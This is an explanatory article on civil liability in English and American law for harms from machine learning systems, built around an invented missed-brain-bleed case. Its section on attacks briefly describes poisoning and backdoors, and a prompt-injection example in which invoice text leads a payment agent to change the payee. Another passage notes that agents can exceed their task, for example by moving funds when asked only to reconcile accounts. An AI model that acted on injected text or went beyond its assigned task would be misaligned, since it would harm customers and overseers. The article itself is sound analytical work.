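# Civil liability for harms caused by failures of machine learning systems in healthcare, defence and finance

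## How these systems fail and what a civil claim requires

Civil liability is the legal responsibility of a person or organisation to compensate someone they have harmed. Hospitals, armed forces and banks use machine learning systems. Such a system consists of software that learns its behaviour from data, instead of following rules written by a programmer, and the product or service the software runs in. When these systems make mistakes, the people harmed (a patient, a civilian near a target, a bank customer) often had no say in their use. To recover money, they have to sue under law that is mostly much older than the technology.

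Courts have decided very little about such claims so far. In the United States, lawsuits over health-related AI are generally at an early stage, with no rulings yet on whether the claimants are right, the Congressional Research Service reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). For England and Wales, the main guide is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 Legal Statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges, lawyers and industry experts. It sets out how existing law would treat harm that nobody intended. The Statement is not law, but courts have cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026). Whittaker, who sat on the expert group behind the new Statement, adds that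 it leaves out issues arising from public authorities' use of AI. It therefore offers little guidance on defence claims.

### Typical systems in the three sectors

A scan reader is software that scores how likely a medical image is to show a particular finding, such as bleeding in the brain on a CT scan of the head. Its developer trained it on past scans that doctors had labelled, rather than writing rules for what a bleed looks like. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts staff or moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue; otherwise the scan keeps its place in the queue.

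A target recogniser works in much the same way on images from a drone or a missile's sensor. It marks an object, labels it as, for example, a "tank" or "truck", and gives a confidence score. An operator may check the label before anyone fires, or the label may feed directly into the weapon's guidance.

A bank's payment-fraud model scores each transfer on factors such as the amount, the payee and the customer's habits, and the bank holds transfers that score too high. A trading model predicts price movements and may place orders itself, so a wrong prediction can cause a loss within seconds.

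All of these systems get some cases wrong even when they work exactly as their developers intended. A lower threshold on the scan reader catches more bleeds but also sends more healthy patients to the front of the queue. A bank that stops more fraud also stops more honest payments. So one wrong output, taken alone, proves neither carelessness nor a defect, and the claimant has to find out why it happened, which can be difficult. According to A&O Shearman's summary in *AI liability*, the taskforce singled out three features of AI that make disputes harder: the relationship between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over the result.

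### Failures without an attacker

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) was written partly for lawyers. It divides failures into intentional ones, where an attacker subverts the system, and unintentional ones, where the system produces a result that is "formally correct but completely unsafe".

Ordinary error is the simplest unintentional failure, as when the scan reader gives a real bleed a low score because the bleed is small or oddly placed.

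A subtler problem, which engineers call distributional shift, arises when the data a system receives in use differs from the data it was tested on. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner, a drone trained on desert images flies over snow, or bank customers change how they pay. The system becomes less accurate even though its software hasn't changed since purchase. Siva Kumar and colleagues list closely related failures, including testing under unrealistic conditions and an inability to handle tilted, zoomed or noisy images.

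Other failures come from how people use or update a system. A clinic may misuse a tool by running children's scans through software that its developer tested only on adults. A developer may release an update that fixes one weakness but creates another, and the hospital may not notice the change.

Agents are programs that take a series of actions, such as sending email or moving money, towards a goal someone has set. An agent can exceed its task, for example by transferring funds between two accounts when a bank asked it to reconcile them. Lawyers disagree about how well existing law fits this. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using agents cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, sees more danger for the companies, because jurors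 may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. The taskforce is confident about existing law in general, but according to A&O Shearman it accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops.

Whom to sue often depends on the type of failure. The likely defendant is the clinic if it misused the system, or the developer if an update was faulty. If the data changed, it could be either, depending on who knew about the change and who had promised to watch for it.

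### Failures that an attacker causes

The standard vocabulary for attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. It excludes plain inaccuracy, which it treats as a separate kind of flaw. The examples in the table are illustrative, and some come from laboratory research.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
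|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack | Alters an input so that a trained model misreads it. The altered input is an adversarial example. | Added noise makes a normal X-ray come out as abnormal. |
| Poisoning attack | Corrupts training or feedback data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. In a backdoor attack, the wrong behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. | False patient records lead a dosing model to recommend the wrong amount of a drug. |
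| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model, library or dataset before the deployer receives it. | A bank downloads a fraud model that someone has already altered. |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a language model reads, so that it acts for the attacker. | Text inside an invoice leads a payment agent to change the payee. |
| Model extraction | Copies a model's behaviour by querying it many times. | A rival rebuilds a lender's credit-scoring model. |
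| Inversion | Recovers private training data from a model. | Researchers reconstruct recognisable faces from a face-recognition model. |
| Membership inference | Finds out whose data the developer used to train a model. | An outsider learns that a certain person's hospital record was in the training set. |

Names for attacks vary between documents, which matters when reading expert reports. Siva Kumar and colleagues call an evasion attack a "perturbation attack" and model extraction "model stealing", while Vassilev and colleagues call the recovery of training data "data reconstruction".

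Evasion, poisoning, supply-chain attacks and prompt injection can make a system do the wrong thing, which can injure a patient or misdirect a payment. In one experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues describe, researchers poisoned 8% of a dataset, and the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin changed by about 75% for half of the patients. Extraction, inversion and membership inference take information instead, and the victim is usually the model's owner or a person whose data was used to train it.

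Many of these attacks involve no break-in. Someone who submits an altered X-ray uses the system as an ordinary user would, and Siva Kumar and colleagues conclude that evasion, poisoning, extraction, inversion and membership inference involve no breach of access in the traditional technical sense. Tampering with a model on its way to the customer does involve such a breach. An attack without a break-in may leave little trace, so a claimant looking at a misread scan may not know at first whether an attacker was involved. Researchers have studied this legal problem since at least *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018).

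### The supply chain and the possible defendants

Several organisations are usually involved in producing one output. The taskforce took its breakdown of their roles from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Whittaker lists the roles as data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties.

The supply chain for a system that reads medical scans might begin with hospitals that provide old scans. A model developer trains a general image model, and an application developer adapts it into a tool for finding bleeds. A cloud company hosts the tool. The hospital that puts it to use is the deployer, and its radiologists are the users. The patient, at the end of the chain, usually has no contract with any of the technology companies. A military chain may add a weapons manufacturer between the application developer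 and the armed force. A bank may fill several of the roles itself.

Long supply chains make faults hard to trace. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that let other industries identify, isolate and correct a failure easily. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) that the scale of AI systems and their wide range of uses make it harder to attribute legal responsibility.

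A claimant cannot sue the machine learning system itself. AI has no legal personality under English law, so it cannot owe duties or incur liability, as SCL explains in *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). For the same reason, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system in the way an employer is liable for the wrongs of an employee, but a hospital can be liable for a nurse who uses the system carelessly. American claimants also sue companies rather than the AI system. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a young user, the defendants include the chatbot's developer and Google.

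The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, warned in a July 2025 discussion paper that this may leave cases in which no person is liable for what an autonomous system does (PPC Land, *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, 2025). One possible reform would be to give AI systems legal personality, though Legal Cheek reports that the Commission thought current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it. A year later, the taskforce concluded instead that someone can generally be held responsible under existing law, but few judges have yet tested that view.

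### Contract, negligence and product liability

A claimant needs a legal basis, a recognised reason why the defendant must pay. The three that matter most here are contract, negligence and product liability. A contract claim depends on a promise. Negligence and product liability belong to tort, the law of civil wrongs that apply whether or not the parties made an agreement.

In contract, the claimant must show a binding agreement, a term that the defendant broke, and a loss that the breach caused. The claimant often doesn't have to prove carelessness. If a developer guaranteed a level of accuracy and the system falls short, the developer is in breach however careful it was. The taskforce expects contract to settle most disputes within the supply chain, where companies negotiate warranties (promises about quality), indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) and limits on liability.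 Contract offers little to people outside that chain. A bank's client normally has a contract to sue on, but an NHS patient generally has none with the hospital, let alone with a software company, and a civilian hit by a mistaken drone strike has none with anyone involved.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that the law required towards the person harmed. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the elements that an American claimant must ordinarily prove, and English law asks for much the same:

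- The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards that person or class of people.
- The defendant breached the duty by falling below the standard of care. For most people the standard is what a reasonable person would have done; for doctors it comes from accepted practice in their profession.
- The claimant suffered a kind of harm that the law recognises.
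- The breach caused the harm. The harm would not have happened but for the breach, and it was a reasonably foreseeable result.

The third element is a particular problem in finance because the loss from a bad trade is pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are less willing to allow negligence claims for this kind of loss.

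Product liability focuses on the condition of the product rather than the defendant's conduct. It is often strict, meaning that it does not depend on carelessness or intent. An American claimant generally has to prove that the defendant was a commercial seller of the product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design, or warnings and instructions.

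American courts disagree about whether software is a "product". Many have said it is not, reasoning that software is closer to a service or to the expression of ideas, but some recent decisions treat it as one. The judge in *Garcia* allowed product claims over the chatbot's design to proceed but dismissed those based on its words. In the United Kingdom, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product, and covers death, personal injury and damage to private property. The new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must put it into national law by December 2026, as K&L Gates notes in *AI Product Liability* (2026).

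### Proof and compensation

A civil claimant must show that each disputed fact is more likely than not, meaning that its probability is above 50%. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it a preponderance of the evidence. It is much lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A claimant with a 55% case on every disputed point wins, but one with a 95% case on duty and breach and a 45% case on causation ordinarily loses.

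A claimant who wins receives damages, which are mainly meant to restore what the claimant lost. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, a defendant who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to property may have to pay the owner $3,000. Awards for injury can also cover pain and suffering. American courts sometimes add punitive damages for especially bad conduct, though legislation may cap the total.

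A regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule even if nobody got hurt, and the money normally goes to the state. An injured person cannot sue merely because a company broke a regulation, unless the law creates a private right to sue. In the United States, state attorneys general are the main enforcers of the consumer protection statutes against unfair and deceptive practices, but many of those statutes also let consumers sue.

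### An invented example: the missed brain bleed

The facts and figures in this example are invented. A man of 58 hits his head in a fall and has a CT scan at an NHS hospital. The scan-reading system scores the scan 0.31, below its alert threshold of 0.50, so the scan joins the routine queue. Five hours later a radiologist opens it and sees a bleed. Surgeons operate, and the man survives with permanent weakness down one side. A neurosurgeon is prepared to testify that an operation within two hours would probably have prevented the weakness.

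The lawyers learn that the hospital replaced its CT scanner two months before the fall, and that the application developer had tested its tool only on images from older machines. The tool caught 94 of every 100 bleeds with the old scanner, as the developer had guaranteed, but it catches 81 with the new one. They also learn that before the hospital bought the tool, its radiologists read every emergency head scan within an hour.

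The hospital has a simple contract claim against the application developer, which guaranteed 94% and delivered 81%. The hospital does not have to show that anyone was careless, though the developer will look for a term that excludes untested scanners or caps what it must pay. The patient was not a party to the contract and generally cannot sue on it.

The patient's natural claim is in negligence against the hospital, which plainly owed him a duty of care. The hospital breached that duty if a competent hospital would have checked the tool again after changing scanners. A check would have found the drop, and the hospital could have gone back to reading scans within the hour, which on the neurosurgeon's evidence would probably have saved him. If the hospital had always taken five hours to read such scans, switching off the tool would have made no difference and causation would be much harder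 to prove. English law may offer him an easier route. A hospital owes its patients a duty it cannot delegate, and an NHS Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the application developer for a defect in the tool, as Deka Chambers explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026). According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks the Trust could be liable for such a fault even if it took all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

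He could also sue the application developer in negligence. According to the taskforce, the developer of a narrow tool may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make errors that would be hard for radiologists to detect and would cause harm. A claim against the company that built the underlying general-purpose image model is much less likely to succeed, because that company may not have foreseen this use.

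In product liability, the patient would argue that the tool was defective because it could not cope with a common type of scanner, or because the developer did not warn that it had never tested the tool on one. The developer would reply that even a sound tool misses some bleeds, and that this may have been one of them. The tool used to miss 6 bleeds in 100 and now misses 19. If the new scanner only added misses, the chance that this miss was one of the 13 extra ones is 13 in 19, or about 68%, which is more likely than not. If the tool now missed only 10 in 100, 4 of those 10 would be extra, and the same argument would fail because the chance would be only 40%. A court would also want evidence about this particular scan, because the calculation treats it as a typical one.

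Even with that evidence, the product claim could depend on how the software was supplied. If the hospital bought the scan reader as part of the CT machine, the Consumer Protection Act may apply. If it subscribed to the same software over the internet, the Act probably does not apply, and the patient would have to prove negligence.

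## Proving negligence: who owed a duty and whether they met it

To win in negligence, the patient with the missed brain bleed must first show that whoever he sues owed him a duty of care. A judge normally decides this as a matter of law, sometimes before the defendant has to hand over any documents. If there was no duty, the claim fails, however careless the defendant was. The patient must then show breach, meaning that the defendant took too little care. This depends on evidence about what the defendant did, and in the United States a jury usually decides it.

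### How courts decide whether a duty exists

English courts look first to precedent when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care. Motorists owe a duty to other road users, manufacturers to consumers and doctors to patients, and courts apply these settled rules without reconsidering whether they are fair. The leading authority is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018). Police officers arresting a suspected drug dealer had collided with a passer-by and fallen on top of her. The Court of Appeal rejected her claim because it did not think a duty would be "fair, just and reasonable". The Supreme Court held that no such general test exists and ruled in her favour.

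A judge needs to go further only when the type of case is new. The judge then looks for the closest decided cases and works out which of their facts mattered legally. If the new case shares those facts, the judge may extend the law by a short step, and considers fairness in deciding whether to do so.

Hospitals owe their patients a duty of care, but the law hasn't settled whether software developers owe those patients one too. The natural comparison is *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman said she found a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer that a friend bought her. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer could owe her a duty even though she had no contract with it. Lord Atkin relied on the fact that nobody between the factory and the drinker could reasonably have been expected to examine the contents. The patient would argue that a low score is like the sealed bottle,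 because it kept everyone from looking at his scan for five hours. The developer would reply that a radiologist eventually reads every scan.

American courts usually start by asking whether the defendant created a risk of physical harm. The Third Restatement of Torts is an influential summary of case law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the Restatement, a court presumes that the defendant owed a duty if its conduct created such a risk (section 7) and owed none if it did not (section 37). Stapleton (2009) points out that the Restatement does not define what it means to "create" a risk. The definition could decide a case about scan-reading software. If radiologists used to read every scan within the hour, the software created a risk by sending the patient to the back of the queue. If he would have waited five hours anyway, the developer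 can argue that it only failed to rescue him from a risk that his fall had created.

Not all states have accepted this scheme. Some courts still treat foreseeability as part of the duty question, some have removed it, and some have rejected the Restatement's approach outright (Steenson, 2023). Arizona has both removed foreseeability and rejected the Restatement's approach. In *Ernest Quiroz Et Ux v. Alcoa Inc* (2018), a family claimed that a man had died because his father brought asbestos home on his work clothes. The Arizona Supreme Court refused to base a duty on foreseeability or the creation of risk. It found no special relationship or public policy that would support a duty, so the family lost. A patient suing a distant software company could face the same obstacle in Arizona, even if the company could easily have foreseen the injury.

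The American Law Institute also has a project specifically on AI, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, to draw up principles from existing tort doctrine. The project was approved in October 2024 and had produced a discussion draft by June 2026.

### From the professional to the model developer

For England and Wales, the fullest treatment is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 130-page Legal Statement. It doesn't bind any court, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes the Statement's warning that nobody should rely on it for "any particular circumstances". But Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive.

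Duty is easiest to prove against the professional who uses the system. A radiologist owes the patient the same duty whether she reads the scan with software or with the naked eye. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* describes the taskforce's general approach as treating AI, in many cases, as a tool in the hands of whoever controls it.

When the deployer is a hospital, its duty of care is nearly as easy to establish, because it knows who its patients are, chose the software, and controls the scanners, staffing and checks. Outside medicine, whether a duty exists depends more on the facts. An employer owes a settled duty to its own workers, but if a company's software agent harms a stranger, the parties may have to argue from first principles about whether the company owed that person a duty.

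The application developer has no relationship with the patient. Under the taskforce's test, its duty depends partly on whether radiologists would struggle to spot the tool's errors, much as the ginger beer case depended on whether anyone could inspect the bottle's contents before they were drunk. Tools that look alike can therefore be treated differently. When software circles a suspected tumour, the radiologist still sees the same image and can disagree. But a mistake in reordering the queue may go unnoticed until a patient has been harmed, so the developer of a queueing tool has a weaker argument against owing a duty.

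American law reached a similar position in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). A car's wooden wheel collapsed and injured the owner, who had bought the car from a dealer. New York's highest court held that Buick owed him a duty because it knew that people other than the dealer would use the car without testing it again. Another company had made the wheel, but the court did not decide whether an injured driver could sue the maker of a component. It doubted this because a defective component would usually cause injury only if the carmaker had also failed to inspect it.

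A general-purpose model resembles that wheel. Its developer may have thousands of business customers and not know that one of them is adapting the model to find brain bleeds, and it can expect that customer to test the result. The taskforce therefore thinks a model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. The case for a duty is weaker for companies further up the supply chain, because they know less about the eventual victim and more people after them could catch the error.

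This reasoning is weaker for a developer that advertises its model for radiology or helps a customer adapt it, because that developer can hardly call the use unforeseeable. It also does not help a company that offers its model directly to the public. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a claim by a man who says that ChatGPT's dangerous and inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI built both the model and the chatbot, so no application developer or radiologist stood between the company and the user. In another case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim against OpenAI is harder to establish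 in that case because a third party chose to commit the crime.

Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This exception could be wide. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that a developer cannot predict which particular false statement a model will produce, and a user cannot predict which series of steps an agent will take. A claimant should therefore describe the foreseeable event broadly. For example, it is foreseeable that an agent might send money to the wrong account, even if nobody could have predicted how it would do so.

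Foreseeability alone also doesn't show how to divide the blame between the hospital and each developer, as *Acting with AI* argues. In practice, the most exposed companies are those between the model developer and the customer, a position A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". An application developer may have to accept liability to its customers while the model developer's standard terms stop it from passing the loss back.

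### Duties that cannot be handed over, and duties taken on

The taskforce describes three ways a duty can arise that do not fit neatly into this chain. The most useful to patients is the non-delegable duty, under which an organisation remains responsible for harm even if it gave the work to a competent contractor. The final Statement covers this duty, which the consultation draft left out.

The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a schoolgirl suffered a serious brain injury during a swimming lesson that contractors ran for her school. The Supreme Court held that the council could be liable for the contractors' negligence. Such a duty arises when a vulnerable person is in the defendant's care and has no control over how the defendant carries out its responsibilities. The defendant must also have handed over a function that is part of its duty to protect that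 person. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) names prisons, care homes and schools as possible settings, and stresses that these duties are rare.

The taskforce's conclusion that an NHS Trust is liable for a faulty diagnostic tool rests on this kind of duty. That conclusion suits patients, but the argument for it is weak if the developer was careful and the tool still had a fault. The council in *Woodland* was liable for its contractors' negligence, whereas here there may be no negligence for which the Trust could be liable.

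The Trust could also argue that it bought a tool rather than delegating a task. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), the House of Lords held that an employer was not liable to a worker for a hidden defect in a hand tool bought from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed that rule for employees in 1969, but not for patients. The patient's best answer is that, unlike a hand tool, software that decides who waits carries out part of the diagnosis. English courts have not decided this point for AI.

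A developer may also take on a duty by its own conduct. The taskforce suggests that a developer that has issued updates to address risks of harm is more likely to have assumed responsibility for those risks. A&O Shearman raises the objection that this appears to punish developers for being careful, but thinks they will still have an incentive to update, because leaving known faults unfixed makes both an injury and a finding of carelessness more likely.

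Little legal authority supports the suggestion. In *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), the Court of Appeal held only that developers who controlled and updated cryptocurrency software arguably owed duties to owners whose coins had allegedly been stolen. Those duties were fiduciary, so they concerned loyalty rather than care. A claimant who relies on a developer's updates would have a stronger case with further evidence, such as the developer's promise to monitor the tool's accuracy at each hospital.

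The last route concerns a defendant that creates a "source of danger" which somebody else then misuses. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to continue against a company involved in selling a ship for scrap, allegedly knowing that it would probably go to Bangladesh, where workers break up ships in dangerous conditions. By analogy, the taskforce says it is "not impossible" that a developer could owe a duty if it released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that the model was capable of certain harms. It expects such cases to be rare, and compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer, who isn't normally liable for stabbings. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage than misuse of a knife. This seems fair, but it helps claimants only a little, because English judges are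 also reluctant to recognise a duty to an unlimited class of people. Duties to guard against attackers raise further problems of causation.

Critics also question the taskforce's general confidence in existing law. According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, the taskforce wanted to reduce legal uncertainty that might slow the adoption of AI. Injured people worry instead about whether they can afford to find out what went wrong. In the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), claimants' lawyers responding to the draft warned that firms may turn down cases because of the uncertainty over proof. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* reports that a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute went further, finding that the law of England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against harm from AI assistants.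 Both sides may be right, since a legal rule can exist and still be too expensive for most people to use.

### Why lost money is harder to recover

Most of the duties described so far protect people from physical injury. A claimant who has lost only money usually needs a contract, an assumption of responsibility or some other special relationship with the defendant.

*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows how English courts limit recovery for financial loss in negligence. Contractors carelessly cut a power cable, and a nearby factory lost electricity for many hours. The metal in its furnace was damaged, and the factory's owner recovered £368 for that damage and £400 for the profit it would have made on that batch. The owner also lost £1,767 of profit on four more batches that it could not melt during the power cut. The Court of Appeal refused to award that sum, although the same carelessness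 caused the loss, because it did not follow from damage to the owner's property.

Courts draw this line mainly because financial loss can spread without natural limit. A collision injures the people in its path, but a faulty price forecast can lose money for everyone who traded on it, and then for their lenders and employees. People who risk financial loss can also often agree in advance who will bear it, unlike a pedestrian and a driver. In *Robinson*, the UK Supreme Court recalled that an earlier, more generous approach to duty had left judges struggling to contain claims for economic loss. American courts apply similar limits under the economic loss rule, which varies considerably between states. The presumption in section 7 of the Restatement covers only physical harm.

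A trading company that loses money because a model wrongly predicts a commodity's price can sue the developer under their contract, if they have one. Otherwise it must show that the developer, judged by its outward conduct, took responsibility towards the company or a small identifiable group. According to HSF Kramer's account of the taskforce's draft, when a chatbot gives false information, the developer generally has to know that somebody is likely to act on it for a known purpose. A company that built a forecasting tool for one client knows this, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't. More detailed rules apply to careless statements and to banks' duties to their customers.

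The rule does not affect financial losses that result from a physical injury. If the patient with the brain bleed can no longer work, he can claim his lost wages in the ordinary way.

### The professional standard of care

Once a duty exists, the claimant must show that the defendant fell below the standard of care. In English law, the starting point for professionals is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A psychiatric patient broke his hips during electroconvulsive treatment given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The jury found for the hospital after the judge told them that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

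*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited this defence. The House of Lords held that expert opinion must have a logical basis, and that a judge may in rare cases reject a practice that experts support. In the missed-bleed example, the hospital might call several experts who say that nobody retests a scan reader after buying a new scanner. Under *Bolam*, that evidence helps the hospital. The patient's lawyer should then ask why nobody does it. If the developer's manual said that the make of scanner did not matter, there is a reason for the practice. If hospitals had never considered the question, the judge has grounds under *Bolitho* to disregard the practice.

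The taskforce applies the same professional standard to the use of AI. It expects a court to criticise a professional who did not investigate a new or untested system before using it, did not understand it well enough or did not oversee its output. Professionals may also breach their duty by entering confidential information into an insecure system or by failing to tell a client that they used AI, though telling the client does not excuse careless work.

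Opaque systems are hard to check, as the taskforce recognised in its draft. HSF Kramer reports two ways a court might respond. It could accept that professionals can reasonably be expected to do only so much monitoring, or decide that a system nobody can check properly was unsuitable for the job. The second response would be much worse for defendants, and it seems most likely where an error could kill and an older method worked well.

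The taskforce's most disputed conclusion is that a professional may be negligent for failing to use AI. Mills & Reeve lists the taskforce's examples: a radiologist who does not use a highly effective and reasonably priced system for finding tumours, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a very large volume of similar transactions, and a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider AI for reviewing a large volume of documents. Slaughter and May calls the conclusion surprising, since AI is only one of many tools a professional could choose.

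The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers thought the radiologist example too simple. In its view, a new technology becomes the required standard only after large studies have shown its benefit and both clinical guidelines and bodies such as the medical royal colleges have recommended it. That better describes how *Bolam* works in practice, because until then many responsible radiologists will be working without the tool. Goldsmith, a member of the Law Society's council, objected that the example counts only the purchase price and leaves out harms such as environmental damage and the loss of human skills. Those harms matter for public policy, but a defendant would struggle to rely on them against a patient whose tumour went unnoticed.

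Developers have no equivalent of the royal colleges to define good practice, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that courts will probably hold them to the standard of experts rather than ordinary users. The taskforce also noted in its draft that a system may learn to work in ways its own developers cannot explain, which can make it difficult to say whether somebody programmed it carelessly. Claimants can avoid much of this difficulty by concentrating on human decisions about testing, release and monitoring. The missed-bleed patient needs to show that a competent developer would have tested the tool on common scanners, or told hospitals that it hadn't, rather than explain why the network gave his scan a score of 0.31.

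### Industry custom and technical standards

Custom gives less protection to defendants who are not exercising professional judgement. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a storm sank coal barges that two tugs were towing along the Atlantic coast. Working radios would have warned the crews of the weather, but most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable. He accepted that an industry's habits often show what is reasonable, but wrote that there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

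*Operational Agency* (2026) applies the case to AI developers and argues that having safety logs and risk assessments creates a duty to act on them. This argument is, if anything, stronger than the original one, because a developer with an alarming log has already been warned, while the tug owners had not bought the equipment that would have warned them. *Operational Agency* notes that a company's internal safety reports are admissible to prove what it knew. A claimant should therefore ask early for test results, complaints and records of known errors.

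*The T.J. Hooper* has less force against American doctors because in most states accepted medical practice still largely defines what the law requires of them. A hospital may therefore face two standards in one trial, one for how its radiologist read the scan and a stricter one for how its managers chose and monitored the software.

Written standards are easier to prove than custom. The US standards institute NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a future NIST standard could become accepted practice. Developers that followed it could cite their compliance as evidence that they had not been reckless. But negligence requires less fault than recklessness, and a developer can follow a general standard and still overlook an obvious danger in its own product. The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects guidance from professional bodies,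 such as the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, to influence how English courts assess the use of AI.

The legal effect of breaking a rule depends on the kind of rule. In many American states, breaking a safety statute establishes breach if the legislature meant the statute to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of person. Departing from a voluntary standard is only evidence of carelessness, and the defendant can try to explain the departure. Obeying a regulation is good evidence of care but usually not a complete defence, unless federal law preempts the claim. The standard must also be the one that applied at the time, so a guideline from 2026 is weak evidence of what a hospital should have done in 2023.

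The developer's own manual is often the most specific document. If it includes an instruction to retest the tool after changing scanners, a hospital that didn't retest will struggle to argue that it acted reasonably. If the manual doesn't cover scanner changes, the hospital can use that omission against the developer.

### Weighing the cost of a precaution

Fifteen years after *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand set out a formula for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

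The figures in this example are invented. A hospital could revalidate its scan-reading software each year by retesting it on the hospital's own recent scans, which would cost $60,000. Without this check, the hospital expects the software to miss two serious cases a year that it should catch, each causing a loss of $250,000. The check would prevent one of these misses.

The correct comparison is between the cost of the check and the loss that the check would prevent:

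- B = $60,000
- P × L = 1 × $250,000 = $250,000

The hospital is negligent if it skips the check. Only the expected loss from the missed case that the check would prevent should count, not the full $500,000 for both, because the other would happen anyway. Counting both doesn't change the result here, but if the check cost $300,000, it would wrongly make the hospital negligent for skipping it.

With the other figures unchanged, the check would stop being worth its cost if that cost rose above $250,000 or the loss per case fell below $60,000. The same is true if it prevented fewer than 0.24 cases a year ($60,000 divided by $250,000), or about one every four years. The hospital's estimate of one prevented case a year could therefore be four times too high and the check would still be worth its cost. The table shows some more realistic changes.

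| Invented facts | Yearly burden | Missed cases prevented per year | Loss prevented per year | Is it negligent to skip the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check a year at the hospital | $60,000 | 1 | $250,000 | Yes |
| A second check in the same year, which catches little more | $60,000 | 0.2 | $50,000 | No |
| One check at a clinic with a tenth of the scans | $60,000 | 0.1 | $25,000 | No |
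| One check by the developer that serves ten such clinics | $60,000 | 1 | $250,000 | Yes |
| One check at the hospital, plus $200,000 for extra radiologists to act on the result | $260,000 | 1 | $250,000 | No |

The figures for the small clinics affect the choice of defendant, because a developer that could test the software once for all ten clinics is careless if it skips the check, even though no single clinic would be. Claims about monitoring often leave out the cost of acting on a check, as the last row shows. That cost belongs in the calculation because a check prevents no harm until somebody acts on it. The patient's lawyer would respond by looking for a cheaper remedy, such as lowering the alert threshold, and would build the case around that.

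The formula is hard to apply at trial because hospitals rarely know how many cases a check would prevent, and a calculation made after an injury tends to exaggerate how obvious the danger was beforehand. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that scholars dispute the formula as a definition of negligence. American judges usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonable person would have done, without giving them an equation. English judges weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the cost of avoiding it, but without a formula.

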